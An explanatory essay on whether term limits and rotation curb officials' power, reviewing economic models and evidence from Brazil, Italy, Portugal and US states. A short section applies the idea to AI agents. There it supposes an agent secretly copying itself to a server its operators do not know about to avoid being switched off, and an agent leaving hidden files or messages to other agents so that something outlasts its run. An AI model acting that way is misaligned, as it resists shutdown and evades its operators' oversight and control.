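# Do time limits on office curb the accumulation of power, and would they restrain AI agents?

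## What are time limits on power supposed to prevent?

A term limit bars a person from holding an office beyond a set number of terms. Under Mexico's strict limit, a president serves six years and may never hold the office again. Term length, by contrast, is the number of years an officeholder may serve after each election, and a country can fix it without limiting the number of terms. India's president serves five years at a time and may stand again without limit. For unelected people, the usual equivalent of a term limit is mandatory rotation, which moves an official to another post or an auditor to another client after a set time. For example, a tax service might send every inspector to a new district after three years.

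Time limits address the worry that people who stay long in a powerful position will make themselves hard to remove and enrich their friends. The first problem, entrenchment, is the growth of a holder's ability to keep power, regardless of how well they do the job. Paul Biya has been president of Cameroon for 44 years. According to *Overstaying Their Welcome*, a report for the American organisation Freedom House (Grothe and Vaughan, 2026), he and the ruling party have kept power through rigged elections, patronage and repression. The second problem is the taking of what economists call rents, which are private gains taken from a position of power at others' expense. A mayor collects a rent by accepting a bribe, or by awarding a road contract at an inflated price to a cousin's firm.

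Incumbency advantage is the extra chance of winning that comes from already holding the office. A governor who opens a new bridge appears on the evening news for free, while a challenger has to buy airtime. High re-election rates are a poor measure of this advantage because a candidate whom voters liked last time will often win again on merit. Fowler (2024) estimates that in American elections, 64 percent of incumbents' success comes from belonging to the party their voters favour, 12 percent from other qualities of the candidate, and 24 percent from the benefits of holding office. The estimate would not apply to a country like Cameroon, where the incumbent controls the vote count.

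### History

The ancient Athenians believed that rotation brought a diversity of interests into government and kept people from using office for private gain, according to *Political Reform and Elite Persistence* (Querubin 2013), a study of term limits in the Philippines. In the fourth century BC, Athens chose most civilian officials by lot. Aristotle records that a citizen could hold each civilian office only once, except for a seat on the Council of Five Hundred, which he could hold twice. Military offices had no limit, so a successful general could serve repeatedly. Athens also had ten auditors examine the accounts of everyone who had held office, and an official whom a jury convicted of embezzlement had to repay ten times the sum.

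The idea returned with the American Revolution. Virginia's Declaration of Rights of 1776 said that legislators and executives should be "reduced to a private station" at fixed periods, so that they would feel the burdens they laid on others. By 1777 seven states limited the number of terms an executive could serve, according to the book chapter *Term Limits in State Legislatures* (2007). The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, barred anyone from serving as a delegate to Congress for more than three years in any six. The delegates who wrote its replacement in 1787 debated a limit for Congress but did not include one, and members of Congress still face none.

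Custom limited US presidents to two terms for a century and a half. George Washington retired after two terms, and his successors kept to that number until Franklin Roosevelt won a third election in 1940 and a fourth in 1944. Congress proposed a formal two-term limit in 1947, amid fears of a lifelong dictatorship, and the states ratified it in 1951, according to the National Archives' *The 22nd Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, ratified February 27, 1951*.

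Term limits elsewhere differ a good deal in strength. The Constitutional Design Group's *Term Length and Term Limits of the Head of State* (2009) classified 570 constitutions written since 1789. Only 18 limited the head of state to one term in a lifetime, as Mexico's does, and 94 set a lifetime limit of two terms. Another 99 banned only consecutive terms, so a president could step down, wait and return, and 46 allowed two terms in a row and then required a break. These four designs cover about 45 percent of the sample, but that share understates how common limits are in modern republics because the sample reaches back to the age of monarchies.

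The Venice Commission's *Report on Term-Limits* (2018) is a better guide to the present day. The commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, compared 58 countries and found that nearly all those with a powerful president restricted re-election. The European exceptions were Azerbaijan, Belarus and Cyprus. In Africa, term limits spread when multiparty elections returned in the 1990s. *Holding the Line*, from the National Democratic Institute in Washington, reports that 43 of 45 African countries with executive presidents adopted a limit. But Grothe and Vaughan find at least 36 countries worldwide where the current head of state has altered such rules or benefited from a change to them.

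Prime ministers almost never face a term limit. According to the Venice Commission, this is because a parliament can dismiss a prime minister at any time, whereas removing a president early requires a slow and difficult impeachment. On this view, a term limit substitutes for a power of dismissal that presidential systems lack.

Much of the variation that researchers study comes from American states. Fowler counts 36 states that limit their governors. *Impact of term limits on state executive elections in 2026*, from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, counts 37 that limit at least some executive offices. Limits on state legislators came mostly in the 1990s, and voters imposed many of them through ballot initiatives. Supporters hoped for fresh ideas and faster turnover of members, according to *State and Local Government*, a University of Central Florida textbook.

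Sixteen states now limit legislators' terms, covering 2,069 of the country's 7,386 state legislative seats, or 28 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *State legislative term limits*. Voters in six more states approved limits, but the legislature repealed them in Idaho and Utah, and courts struck them down in the other four. Of the sixteen states with limits, six ban legislators who reach the limit from serving in the same chamber again. The other ten limit only consecutive service, so a member can move to the other chamber, or sit out, usually for two years, and run again. The details are still in dispute, and the Nebraska and North Dakota legislatures have sent amendments to the November 2026 ballot, according to the Council of State Governments' CSG Midwest newsletter *Capital Closeup* (2025). Nebraska's would raise the limit from two consecutive four-year terms to three.

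### What a limit might change

The simplest argument for time limits is that they restrict how much power an officeholder can accumulate. Leaders gain favours owed, loyal appointees, campaign money and inside knowledge over years in office, and a fixed exit cuts this short. The Venice Commission warns that without a limit a president may become a "republican monarch". Grothe and Vaughan cite Azerbaijan, where they say President Ilham Aliyev's family has become more deeply involved in corruption and money laundering since the country abolished its limit in 2009. This sequence is weak evidence that abolishing the limit caused the change, because a president strong enough to abolish a limit was probably entrenched already. The Venice Commission notes that democratic quality declined in Venezuela, Nicaragua and the Dominican Republic after limits were removed, but says the strength and direction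 of the link still need study.

A limit may also shorten the holder's horizon, meaning how far ahead they look when making choices. A mayor who must leave in two years gains little from building a network of contractors that would take ten years to become useful. But the same end date also removes the fear of losing the next election, so a shorter horizon could make the mayor either more or less restrained.

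A term limit also forces an open contest at regular intervals, which gives opposition parties a realistic hope of winning and, the Venice Commission suggests, less reason to attempt a coup. It may also help voters replace long-serving legislators. In many legislatures, the longest-serving members get the best committee posts and bring the most money to their districts, so each district loses by replacing its own veteran, even if all the districts would be better off replacing theirs together. Querubin credits this argument to a 1993 model by Dick and Lott, in which a term limit helps because it retires all the veterans at once.

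Fowler objects that the rule disqualifies only the candidate whom voters last chose, who is therefore probably better than average. Fowler compares this to forcing a company to dismiss a successful chief executive at the end of the year. Whether the objection holds depends largely on why incumbents win. A limit removes good officeholders if they win because voters prefer them, but it allows competition that elections alone did not if they win because the office shields them from challengers. Fowler's own figures support the first explanation, at least in the United States, though the 24 percent share due to the office itself is not negligible.

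Whichever of these effects dominates, removing a person from office does not determine what happens to the power they held. For example, a governor might steer contracts to friends and have to leave after eight years. The arrangement may collapse when the governor leaves, so that the successor has to start from nothing and there is less concentrated power in total. The governor's sister may instead win the seat and hold the same power. Or the governor, with no further election to face, may spend the last four years taking more and working less, so that the power is no smaller and its use is worse.

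A family can keep power despite term limits, as the Marcos family did in the Philippines. Philippine law limits governors and members of congress to three consecutive three-year terms. In the province of Ilocos Norte, Querubin reports, Ferdinand Marcos Jr. served as governor and his sister Imee as congresswoman from 1998 until both reached the limit in 2007. He then won her seat in congress, and a cousin won the governorship. Officials may also keep power by moving to a different post. The Venice Commission's *Report on Term-Limits Part II* gives the example of American state officials who reach their limit and move on to Congress. Term limits can also shift power to other people, including some who never stand for election. Fowler cites research in which legislators under term limits lost influence to staff, bureaucrats and governors.

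Researchers can't distinguish these outcomes using turnover statistics. The number of new officeholders in Ilocos Norte would have risen in 2007 just as it would have if the family had actually been defeated. To find out whether a limit reduced power, a researcher has to track relatives, allies and advisers, and measure what officeholders did with their time in office.

### The same idea applied to AI agents

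An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions in pursuit of an objective. A coding agent, for example, might read a bug report, search the program, edit several files and run tests until the bug is fixed. Power-seeking in such a system means gaining resources, influence or freedom from correction because these help with many goals. An agent told to keep a website online might copy itself to a second server that its operators do not know about, since it is more likely to keep the site running if nobody can switch it off. An agent can seek power without anything like ambition, because money, computing power and passwords are useful for almost any task.

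Most current agents run on a language model, a program that produces text and can use that text to operate other software. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In one common form of training, the model attempts a task many times, and each attempt receives a reward, a number that measures how well it went. The training procedure then changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An episode is a single run of an agent with a definite end, after which the reward for that run no longer changes.

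The weights normally stay fixed after training. During a run, the agent's working memory changes, which holds its instructions, the steps it has taken so far and their results. Some agents can also save notes or files for later runs. Erasing all of this does not change the weights.

Designers can also decide how much the future counts. They do it with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, usually written γ, by which the value of a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. The total that the agent tries to make large is then

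r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 100 that lies ten steps away counts for about 35. With γ at 0.5 it counts for about 0.1, and with γ at 0 only the immediate reward counts at all. Values near 1 stretch the horizon quickly. An endless stream of one point per step is worth 10 in total when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

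Three kinds of time limit are possible for an agent. An episode limit caps how long a run may last, in hours or number of actions, and is the closest equivalent to a fixed term of office. For example, a coding agent might have to stop after two hours even if it had not found the bug.

A forced reset clears an agent's working memory or its surroundings before the next run. Operators might delete its notes, cancel its passwords and start it on a fresh computer. The agent is then like a tax inspector who has been moved to a district where he knows nobody. But rotation also gives the old district a different inspector, whereas a reset agent has the same weights and therefore the same tendencies. To get the equivalent of a new officeholder, operators would have to install a different model.

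An agent with a short-horizon objective ignores the distant future, either because its discount factor is low or because it counts only the reward from the present episode. Researchers call such an agent myopic. Human office has no real equivalent, because a law can force a governor to leave in January but can't stop the governor from caring who comes next.

Episode limits and resets change an agent's circumstances without changing its aims. An agent that has only two hours but cares about next year still has a reason to use that time to create something that will outlast the run, such as a hidden file or a message to another agent, much as the Marcoses passed their seats to one another. A short-horizon objective changes what the agent aims for. If training does instil it, the agent has no use for power that would help only after the run, even where nothing would stop it from acquiring some,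 though it would still have a use for power that helps before the run ends.

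## How does a fixed end date change an officeholder's incentives?

Since the 1970s, economists have modelled how an end date gives officeholders less reason to build up power but also less reason to fear the voters. Their models differ on whether a limit leaves the public better or worse off.

### Why the last term is different

The case against limits goes back to Barro's *The Control of Politicians* (1973). In this model, an official draws a salary and can also collect what Barro calls political income, for example by overpaying a contractor who returns part of the money as campaign contributions or a future job. The official can collect more when the government spends more, and so wants a bigger budget than the public does. Voters respond by setting a ceiling on spending and re-electing the official only if spending stays under it.

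The ceiling can't be too strict, because the official always has the option of taking everything now and going home. Call the most that the official can take in a term M, and the smaller amount available under the ceiling m. Suppose that the salary equals what the official would earn in an ordinary job, and let δ be the discount factor over one whole term. An official with one more term in view stays under the ceiling as long as

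M − m < δM

The left side is the income the official gives up now, and the right side is the income the official would lose next term if voted out. Voters can therefore limit the official's take to (1 − δ)M, but no lower. With four-year terms and a discount rate of 5 percent a year, δ is about 0.82, so an official who could take 100 will settle for 18. With two-year terms the figure falls to about 10, because the reward for good behaviour arrives sooner.

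Barro finds that an official takes the same amount in every term but the last, however many terms remain. In the final term the threat disappears and the official takes the full 100. This is the last-period effect, and an official in the final term is a lame duck. A term limit makes final terms more common. With the numbers above, an official who serves six terms takes 18 in each of the first five and 100 in the last, an average of 32 per term. A two-term limit raises the average to 59, and a one-term limit raises it to 100. Barro concludes that restrictions on tenure are undesirable.

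The conclusion assumes that only an election can discipline a lame duck. Barro mentions two alternatives. The state could pay a pension that an official forfeits by misbehaving in the final term, an idea he takes from the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler. Political parties, which outlast their members, could also reward good conduct with later appointments. An official who wants to run for a different office, such as a governor planning to run for the Senate, also still has voters to please.

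Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, pointed out that expected misbehavior in the last term also removes restraint in earlier terms. If voters know that an official will misbehave in the last term, they should refuse to elect anyone to it. The second-to-last term then becomes the last, so the official misbehaves in that one, and the argument repeats back to the first term. Under a two-term limit, nobody would win a second term, and first-term officials would have no reason to restrain themselves. Voters often do give presidents and governors a second term, so the theory has to explain why.

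Ferejohn avoids the problem by assuming that careers have no known end. Voters in this model see results but not effort, and results also depend on luck. They re-elect anyone who meets a set standard. The official first sees how favourable conditions are, then either does just enough to meet the standard or, if conditions are too bad, does nothing and accepts defeat. In the simplest version, the official makes an effort half the time. Up to a point, voters can enforce a higher standard when the official values staying in office more. A term limit lowers that value, so it should weaken voters' control in the earlier terms as well as the last one.

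Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment also titled *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, corrected an error in this analysis. Voters do better with standards that become more lenient over time than with the constant standard Ferejohn thought best, because the prospect of easier later terms gets more effort out of the official early on. The correction strengthens the case against limits, since a limit removes some of those later terms.

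### How a limit can help voters choose

Barro and Ferejohn assume that politicians are all alike, so elections serve only as a threat. Smart and Sturm (2013), in *Term limits and electoral accountability*, assume instead that some politicians share voters' goals and others are biased. They find that the threat of losing office can make even politicians who share voters' goals behave badly.

In a hypothetical town, each mayor must decide whether to pay for a flood barrier that is unnecessary 60 percent of the time. The mayor knows whether the town needs it, but the voters never find out. An honest mayor wants to build only when the barrier is needed, 40 percent of the time. A biased mayor, who gains from construction contracts, wants to build 90 percent of the time. Voters therefore treat building as a sign of bias and re-elect only mayors who refuse. If careers can last indefinitely and mayors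 are patient, every mayor refuses, including honest ones who know that a flood is coming. The town gets the right decision 60 percent of the time, and the voters learn nothing about whom they elected.

Under a two-term limit, a mayor who gives up a preferred decision to win re-election gains at most one more term, which is worth less than a term today. Mayors therefore make the decision they prefer, which Smart and Sturm call the truthfulness effect. If 80 percent of candidates are honest, first-term mayors make the right decision 90 percent of the time. Biased mayors build more often and so lose more often. Half of first-term mayors win re-election, and 96 percent of those winners are honest. This selection effect gives voters a reason to elect a mayor to a final term, because a second-term mayor is more likely to be honest than a newcomer, even though the mayor no longer faces the threat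 of losing an election.

The limit helps only if enough candidates are honest. With the same figures and a discount factor of 0.95, it still helps slightly when only 20 percent of candidates are honest. At 10 percent it does harm, because the town gets the right decision about 57 percent of the time instead of 60. Smart and Sturm also show that the limit doesn't help if voters can observe whether the barrier was needed, since they could then punish wrong decisions. It also doesn't help if politicians are so impatient that they act on their real preferences even without a limit.

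In the basic model, two terms are better than one because a one-term limit gives voters no chance to keep the honest mayors. The reverse can be true if politicians care mostly about the prestige of office. They will then hide their preferences to win even one extra term, and a one-term limit may be the only way to stop them. The model also predicts that officials serve voters better on average in their final term than in their first. Smart and Sturm acknowledge that this appears to conflict with evidence that Brazilian mayors are more corrupt when they cannot run again.

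A limit may also help voters who already know how good each candidate is. In Gieczewski's *Term Limits and Bargaining Power in Electoral Competition* (2021), a strong candidate can insist on unpopular policies because the alternative is a weaker rival. Voters lose much more by rejecting the strong candidate if the rival might then stay for twenty years than if the rival must leave after one term. The limit therefore gives voters more bargaining power, but it also forces them to discard good incumbents, as Fowler objected. Gieczewski finds that a one-term limit is best when politicians usually want different policies from voters, and that no limit is best when they usually agree. If running for office is expensive, a limit may also discourage able people from running.

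### Settled rulers and passing ones

These models are about elections, but the economist Mancur Olson made an argument for long horizons that applies even to rulers who face no election. His *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) starts with the Chinese warlords of the 1920s. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed people heavily but also fought off roaming bandits such as White Wolf, and most people in Feng's territory seem to have preferred him to the bandits.

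Olson argues that a roving bandit takes everything because the next bandit will take whatever is left. A stationary bandit expects to return next year, so he takes only part of the harvest and leaves farmers a reason to plant again. Such a ruler also gains from keeping order and building roads. If he collects a third of any increase in national income, he gains by spending on public goods until the last dollar spent adds only three dollars to that income.

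A settled ruler who expects to leave soon goes back to behaving like a roving bandit. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and yields 10 a year in tax. Ignoring discounting, a ruler gains more by seizing the mill than by taxing it if he expects to last five years, but not if he expects to last twenty. Olson argues that this is why subjects might sincerely wish a king a long life and might prefer a dynasty, since a king who cares about an heir looks further ahead.

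This is a warning against short tenure, but it applies only partly to term limits. Olson admits that democratic leaders may have even shorter horizons than autocrats, but says secure democracies still do better because courts protect property and contracts whoever is in office. A lame-duck president, for example, can't normally seize private property. A short horizon still matters for things courts don't protect, such as whether a mayor maintains the sewers.

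A ruler who expects to stay in power for a long time can still be harsh. Olson's stationary bandit raises taxes until any further increase would reduce revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on an economics blog, objects that Stalin and Mao were stationary bandits and did not behave like profit-maximisers. A ruler who wants something other than revenue may use a secure position to do far more damage than a passing thief.

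Campante, Chor and Do (2008), in *Instability and the Incentives for Corruption*, combine Olson's argument with the worry about entrenchment. In their model, an official can steal public money directly or sell licences to private firms for bribes. Less secure officials steal more because they may soon lose office. But a firm will pay a large bribe for a ten-year mining licence only if it expects the official to stay in office and honour the deal. As officials become more secure, theft falls and bribery grows, so total corruption first declines and then rises. They cite Mexico under its long-ruling Institutional Revolutionary Party and Indonesia under Suharto as examples of stable and corrupt government.

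Campante and colleagues suggest allowing re-election up to a limit. This suggestion goes somewhat beyond their model, in which an official faces the same risk of removal in every period and never knows when it will happen. A known end date also lets firms count the years left and stop offering long-term deals as it approaches.

In the model in *Political tenure, term limits and corruption* (Tsur, 2022), officials get better at providing public services over time, and the dishonest ones also get better at embezzling. Stricter limits make corruption more frequent because more officials have little to lose, but they reduce the expected cost of each incident because fewer officials have had time to become skilled thieves. The total cost can rise or fall. For example, it falls if ten thefts of $1 million replace four thefts of $5 million. A limit also does more harm in jobs that take a long time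 to learn.

### A worked example

A simple example combines the restraint that elections impose with the growth of an official's contacts. Suppose a first-term official can take 10, or can take only 6 and raise the chance of re-election from 20 percent to 80 percent. The second term is the last, and by then the official has built up enough contacts to take 15. The discount factor from one term to the next is 0.9.

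| First-term choice | Taken now | Expected value of second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 6 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 15 = 10.8 | 16.8 |
| Take the maximum | 10 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 15 = 2.7 | 12.7 |

The official restrains themselves, as Barro would predict. But the public also pays for the second term. Out of every 100 officials, 80 serve twice, so the group serves 180 terms. They take 600 in their first terms and 1,200 in their second, and the average per term is

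(6 + 0.8 × 15) / 1.8 = 10

Under a one-term limit, every official is a lame duck without contacts and takes 10. The public therefore loses the same amount under both rules, even though the two-term rule makes first-term officials behave much better.

The tie depends on a second-term official taking 15. If contacts added nothing and the official took 10, the average under the two-term limit would be 7.8, and that limit would be clearly better. If the official took 20, the average would be 12.2, and the one-term limit would be better. The two-term limit is better only when the second-term take is below 15, because only then does electoral restraint prevent more taking than contacts add.

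Contacts matter even more when there is no limit. Suppose officials can run forever, always restrain themselves, and have an 80 percent chance of winning each election, so that they serve five terms on average. If the restrained take stays at 6, the average take per term is also 6, and having no limit is the best of the three rules. It becomes the worst if contacts raise the restrained take by 3 each term, to 9, 12 and so on, because the average is then 18. A rise of only 1 per term is enough to make having no limit as bad as the two-term limit.

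*Can resource windfalls reduce corruption?* (2023) models a state that suddenly earns more from natural resources. With unlimited re-election, dishonest officials in the model postpone theft because there will be more to steal later, and they behave well in the meantime to stay in office. A term limit weakens this effect and may reverse it, since some officials would rather take the money and step down.

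The example leaves out differences in honesty and skill. It also assumes that voters re-elect restrained officials 80 percent of the time, even though those officials will then take 15 and a newcomer would take only 6. By Ferejohn's reasoning, these voters are making a mistake unless they gain something else from the officials' experience or from having screened the candidates.

Theory alone therefore can't determine whether a limit reduces what officials take. Researchers need to measure how much more officials take when they cannot run again than comparable officials who can, and how much good behaviour improves the chance of re-election. They also need to know how quickly officials' ability to take grows with time in office, and whether their ability to govern grows faster. A simple comparison of first and final terms won't separate these effects, because voters chose to keep the officials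 who reach a final term. Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2018) propose to separate discipline from selection by fitting an explicit model of voters and politicians to data. Researchers must also record both the number of thefts and the size of each, since Tsur's model predicts that a limit pushes the two in opposite directions. They need to account for relatives and later posts too, because an official who expects to keep power through either has not really reached a last term.

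## Do officials who cannot be re-elected take more or less?

### Corruption among Brazilian mayors

Much of the evidence comes from Brazil, where mayors must step down after two consecutive terms. In 2003 the federal government began auditing municipalities chosen by public lottery. Ten to fifteen auditors spent about a week in each town, checking accounts, inspecting building sites and hearing complaints. In Itapetinga, in the state of Bahia, auditors found that the town had invited bids to supply school lunches 16 times and received only one bid for 12 of them. Each invitation was posted an hour before the deadline, and only a firm owned by the mayor's brother replied in time.

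Ferraz and Finan (2009), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used audit reports on 496 municipalities to add up the money involved in rigged procurement, missing funds and inflated bills. Under second-term mayors, this money made up 7.4 percent of the federal funds audited. The share was 2.0 percentage points, or 27 percent, lower under first-term mayors, who could still run again. Adjusting for the characteristics of the mayor and the town widens the gap to 2.7 points, or about R$148,000 (US$55,000) per municipality. First-term mayors also committed 22 percent fewer corrupt acts, so a few very large thefts can't explain the result.

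Second-term mayors also differ from first-term mayors in having won twice and had four more years to practice stealing. Ferraz and Finan therefore looked at towns where the incumbent had narrowly won or lost the previous election. Chance plays a large part in such results, so the two groups of towns should be alike. The gap was 2.9 to 3.7 points, though with 328 towns the estimates are imprecise. To test for experience, they compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who had already held the job some years earlier. If practice explained the gap, it should have shrunk, but it was 3.9 points. Those earlier mayors may have lost their contacts while out of office, but the gap was still 2.9 points when the comparison group also included people who had just served on the local council.

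The hope of winning higher office seems to restrain officials who cannot be re-elected, as Barro suggested it would. Second-term mayors who ran for higher office in 2006 had misused 4.9 percentage points less of the audited money than other second-term mayors. Ferraz and Finan are cautious about this result because a bad audit might itself have discouraged a mayor from running.

In towns with no local radio station or newspaper, second-term mayors misused almost 10 points more than first-term mayors, compared with 1.4 points more in towns that had one. The gap was also small in towns with a public prosecutor, and it disappeared where the mayor's party held 55 percent of the council seats. Ferraz and Finan think first-term mayors there were so sure of re-election that they were as corrupt as second-term mayors.

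### Legal penalties as a substitute for elections

These audits all date from the first years of the programme. Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025), in *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, extended the analysis to 2,197 audits from between 2003 and 2015. Because the reports run to about 185,000 pages, the researchers used GPT-4, a language model, to process the relevant passages and answer five questions about each audit, such as how much money had gone missing.

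First-term mayors again looked slightly more honest. Audits were 4.7 percentage points less likely to find any corruption under them, against an average of 77 percent. The share of money misused and the number of corrupt acts were also slightly lower, but those differences could easily be due to chance. The comparison of close elections was too imprecise to settle the matter. The estimate was that audits were 7.4 points less likely to find any corruption under first-term mayors, with a plausible range from 24.5 points less likely to 19.5 points more likely.

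Some of the shrinkage might come from the coding. GPT-4's figures for the share of money misused had a correlation of 0.44 to 0.47 with those of human readers, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, though human readers' figures also had a correlation of only 0.48 to 0.71 with one another. GPT-4 also found about half as many corrupt acts per report as Ferraz and Finan did for the same years. But coding is probably not the main reason, because GPT-4's results and two sets of human coding all pointed to less corruption among first-term mayors in the audits of 2003 and 2004. The gap itself changed over time, falling close to zero for the two mayoral terms from 2005 to 2012 and becoming large again from 2013 to 2015.

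Dahis and colleagues think the courts may explain this pattern. Suppose a crooked contract is worth 50 to a mayor, and a first-term mayor would lose a second term worth 60 if caught. The first-term mayor refuses the contract and the lame duck accepts it. If prosecutors then become active enough to add an expected penalty of 55 for everyone, the lame duck refuses too. The law now deters both mayors, so the gap between them disappears and corruption falls. A small gap can therefore be a good sign, although it was a bad one in the towns with safe majorities.

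The timing of convictions fits this explanation. Mayors who won office in 2004 and 2008 were more likely than those who won in 2000 to face a case within five years that ended in conviction. The likelihood then fell sharply for those who won in 2012, just as the gap between first and second terms returned. But this comparison covers only four groups of mayors, and convictions can also rise because mayors commit more crimes, not just because prosecutors work harder. Ferraz and Finan's finding that the gap was already small in towns with a prosecutor gives the explanation some support.

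Party recruitment may also have played a part. The Workers' Party doubled its number of mayors after winning the presidency in 2002, and it may have screened its new candidates less carefully. Its first-term mayors looked more corrupt than others between 2005 and 2012, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the human-coded datasets. Dahis and colleagues found no sign that lame ducks had become more interested in higher office, a change that might have explained their better conduct.

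### Fewer partners near the end

Portugal gives the opposite result. A 2005 law limited its mayors to three consecutive terms and first forced mayors out at the 2013 elections. *Effectiveness of Term Limits Combating Administrative Corruption* (Rodriguez, 2025) found that corruption-related offences by career public servants were much less common in towns whose mayors could not run again than in towns whose mayors could.

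Rodriguez's explanation is that corrupt deals depend on both sides expecting the relationship to last. A planning officer who bends the rules for the mayor's friends expects protection and favours in return, perhaps for years. Once everyone knows when the mayor will leave, the officer can expect little and still has to work under the next mayor. By the same reasoning, we would expect firms to stop offering long-term bribes as an official's exit approaches.

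The finding concerns the mayors' subordinates, so it doesn't directly contradict the Brazilian result. A lame-duck mayor could steal more alone but find fewer people willing to help. Offences are also recorded only if someone notices them, and a departing mayor may supervise staff less closely. There may also have been less to steal, since other research found that the same mayors started fewer investment projects.

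Tsur (2026), in *Term limits and corruption*, applied a similar idea to American governors. Tsur's earlier model predicted that limits would make corrupt acts more frequent but smaller, and the new paper attributes the smaller size to officials having less time to build a network. In the American data, weaker restraint in the term before the last could make corruption 28 percent more frequent. Total corruption would then fall only if the average act shrank by more than 22 percent. Tsur finds that it did, and that states with stricter limits had less corruption overall.

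Tsur's measure of total corruption is the weak point. Nobody has a complete record of what corruption costs each state, so Tsur uses economic growth as a stand-in, because corrupt places tend to grow more slowly. But a state's growth also depends on its industries, its migrants and how poor it was to begin with. Fourteen states, many of them Southern, moved from one-term to two-term limits in the second half of the twentieth century. Their economies grew by an average of 2.4 percent a year, compared with 2.0 percent in six states that never had limits, but their incomes were also about a quarter lower. A poor state that is catching up may grow quickly however much its governors steal. Tsur's result supports the predicted trade-off but does not reliably measure its size.

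### How connections build up

Tsur's argument depends on corrupt networks growing with time in office, and the most direct test of this comes from Italy. Coviello and Gagliarducci, in *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, studied 28,058 auctions for public works that Italian towns held between 2000 and 2005. A town sets a maximum price for a job, such as resurfacing a road, and firms compete by offering a percentage reduction. If a mayor and a contractor collude, fewer outside firms should bid, and the town should get a smaller reduction.

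Coviello and Gagliarducci first compared mayors who had narrowly won another term with newcomers who had narrowly beaten an incumbent. An extra term in office reduced the number of bidders by 11.5 percent, from an average of about 21. It also made the winning firm's price reduction 5.7 percent smaller, which adds about €3,400 to the cost of a typical €540,000 project. Firms from the same region won 5 percent more often, and the share of a mayor's contracts going to the firm that won the most rose by about a quarter.

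The extra cost is only 0.6 percent of the project, so a town loses far less on each contract than the Brazilian figures might suggest. Still, one would expect this pattern if mayors and firms slowly learned whom they could trust. Long-serving mayors also relied more on the same municipal official to run their auctions. They didn't seem to get better work for the extra money, since their projects finished about a month later with each additional term. They also paid more for standard supplies, whose quality varies little. But Coviello and Gagliarducci had no direct evidence of bribes, and some mayors may simply have grown comfortable with familiar contractors.

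Only 22 of the 1,553 second-term mayors in this comparison could run again, which makes it hard to separate the effect of long service from the effect of having no next election. A second comparison separates them better. Italy introduced a two-term limit in March 1993 but did not count terms that had already begun, so a mayor first elected in 1992 could stay one term longer than a mayor first elected in 1994. By the early 2000s, most mayors in both groups were in their last permitted term, but some had served longer. In this comparison, an extra term reduced the number of bidders by 16.7 percent and the winning reduction by 9.9 percent. However, the same reform changed how towns elected their mayors, so the two groups may have attracted different kinds of candidate.

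With length of service held constant, Italian lame ducks ran slightly better auctions than mayors who could run again. They attracted about 10 percent more bidders, and local firms won less often. Coviello and Gagliarducci point out that 46 percent of mayors who reached the limit soon won another post in the same town government, such as a council seat, so they still had voters to please. Lame ducks ran better auctions than other mayors in large cities, where a mayor has a better chance of moving up to higher office, but worse ones in small towns.

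### Effort and competence

Officials can also fail the public without stealing, by working less or by leaving just as they become good at the job. Economists first looked for such effects in American state budgets. Besley and Case (1995), in *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?*, studied governors from 1950 to 1986 and found that taxes and spending were higher when a governor could not run again, but only under Democrats. They interpreted this as a loss of discipline. The effect faded away when they later extended the data to the mid-1990s.

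*Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) used changes in states' term limits to separate the effect of being able to seek re-election from the effect of competence. In the 1950s most governors who faced a limit could serve only one term, so lame ducks were usually newcomers. As states moved to two-term limits, more lame ducks were governors whom voters had already re-elected. The paper compared two groups with first-term governors who could not run again. First-term governors who could run again had equal experience but more reason to work hard. Second-term lame ducks had no more reason to work hard than the baseline group, but they had won re-election and had four more years of experience.

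| Compared with a first-term governor who could not run again | First-term governor who could run again | Second-term governor who could not |
|---|---|---|
| State spending per person | about 5% lower | about 4% lower |
| State taxes per person | about 4% lower | about 3% lower |
| Interest rate on state debt | 0.06 points lower | 0.07 points lower |
| Annual economic growth | 0.7 points higher | 0.5 points higher (uncertain) |

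The gain from facing another election was therefore about as large as the gain from being a proven governor. Under a two-term limit, the governors in the second column spend only about one percent less than those in the third. The lame ducks' greater competence masks the effect of their weaker incentives, so a researcher who compares only these two groups will conclude that elections hardly matter. This would explain why Besley and Case's effect disappeared.

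The study by Alt and colleagues could overstate how well elections work if the chance of a second term attracts better candidates. New governors had slightly more political experience after a state changed its rule, but the increase was under two years and could be due to chance. The results also held when the researchers left out the governor in office at the time of each change. They could not tell whether second-term governors were better because voters had weeded out the bad ones or because practice had improved them. This matters for policy because a two-term limit keeps one round of weeding out but loses whatever a governor might learn after eight years. Their measures also assume that voters want lower taxes and spending, which won't be true everywhere.

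State legislators provide a better test of effort because many serve three or more terms before they reach a limit. Their conduct in the last term can be compared with their own earlier conduct, so differences between legislators in talent or honesty do not affect the comparison. In a sample of about 6,200 legislators, those in their final term missed 12.7 percent of votes, compared with an expected rate of about 10 percent. They also sponsored about 6 percent fewer bills and did about 8 percent less committee work. Parties assign committee seats and may have passed over departing members, but attending votes is mostly a personal choice. Being unable to run again seems to have made legislators less diligent, but their voting did not become more extreme or more moderate.

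The legislators used for comparison are usually newer. If newcomers improve quickly and veterans do not, a veteran can appear to be slacking when the newcomer is just catching up. Allowing for this made the drop somewhat smaller in some calculations. The drop became larger when the comparison was with equally senior legislators in New York and Texas, which have no term limits.

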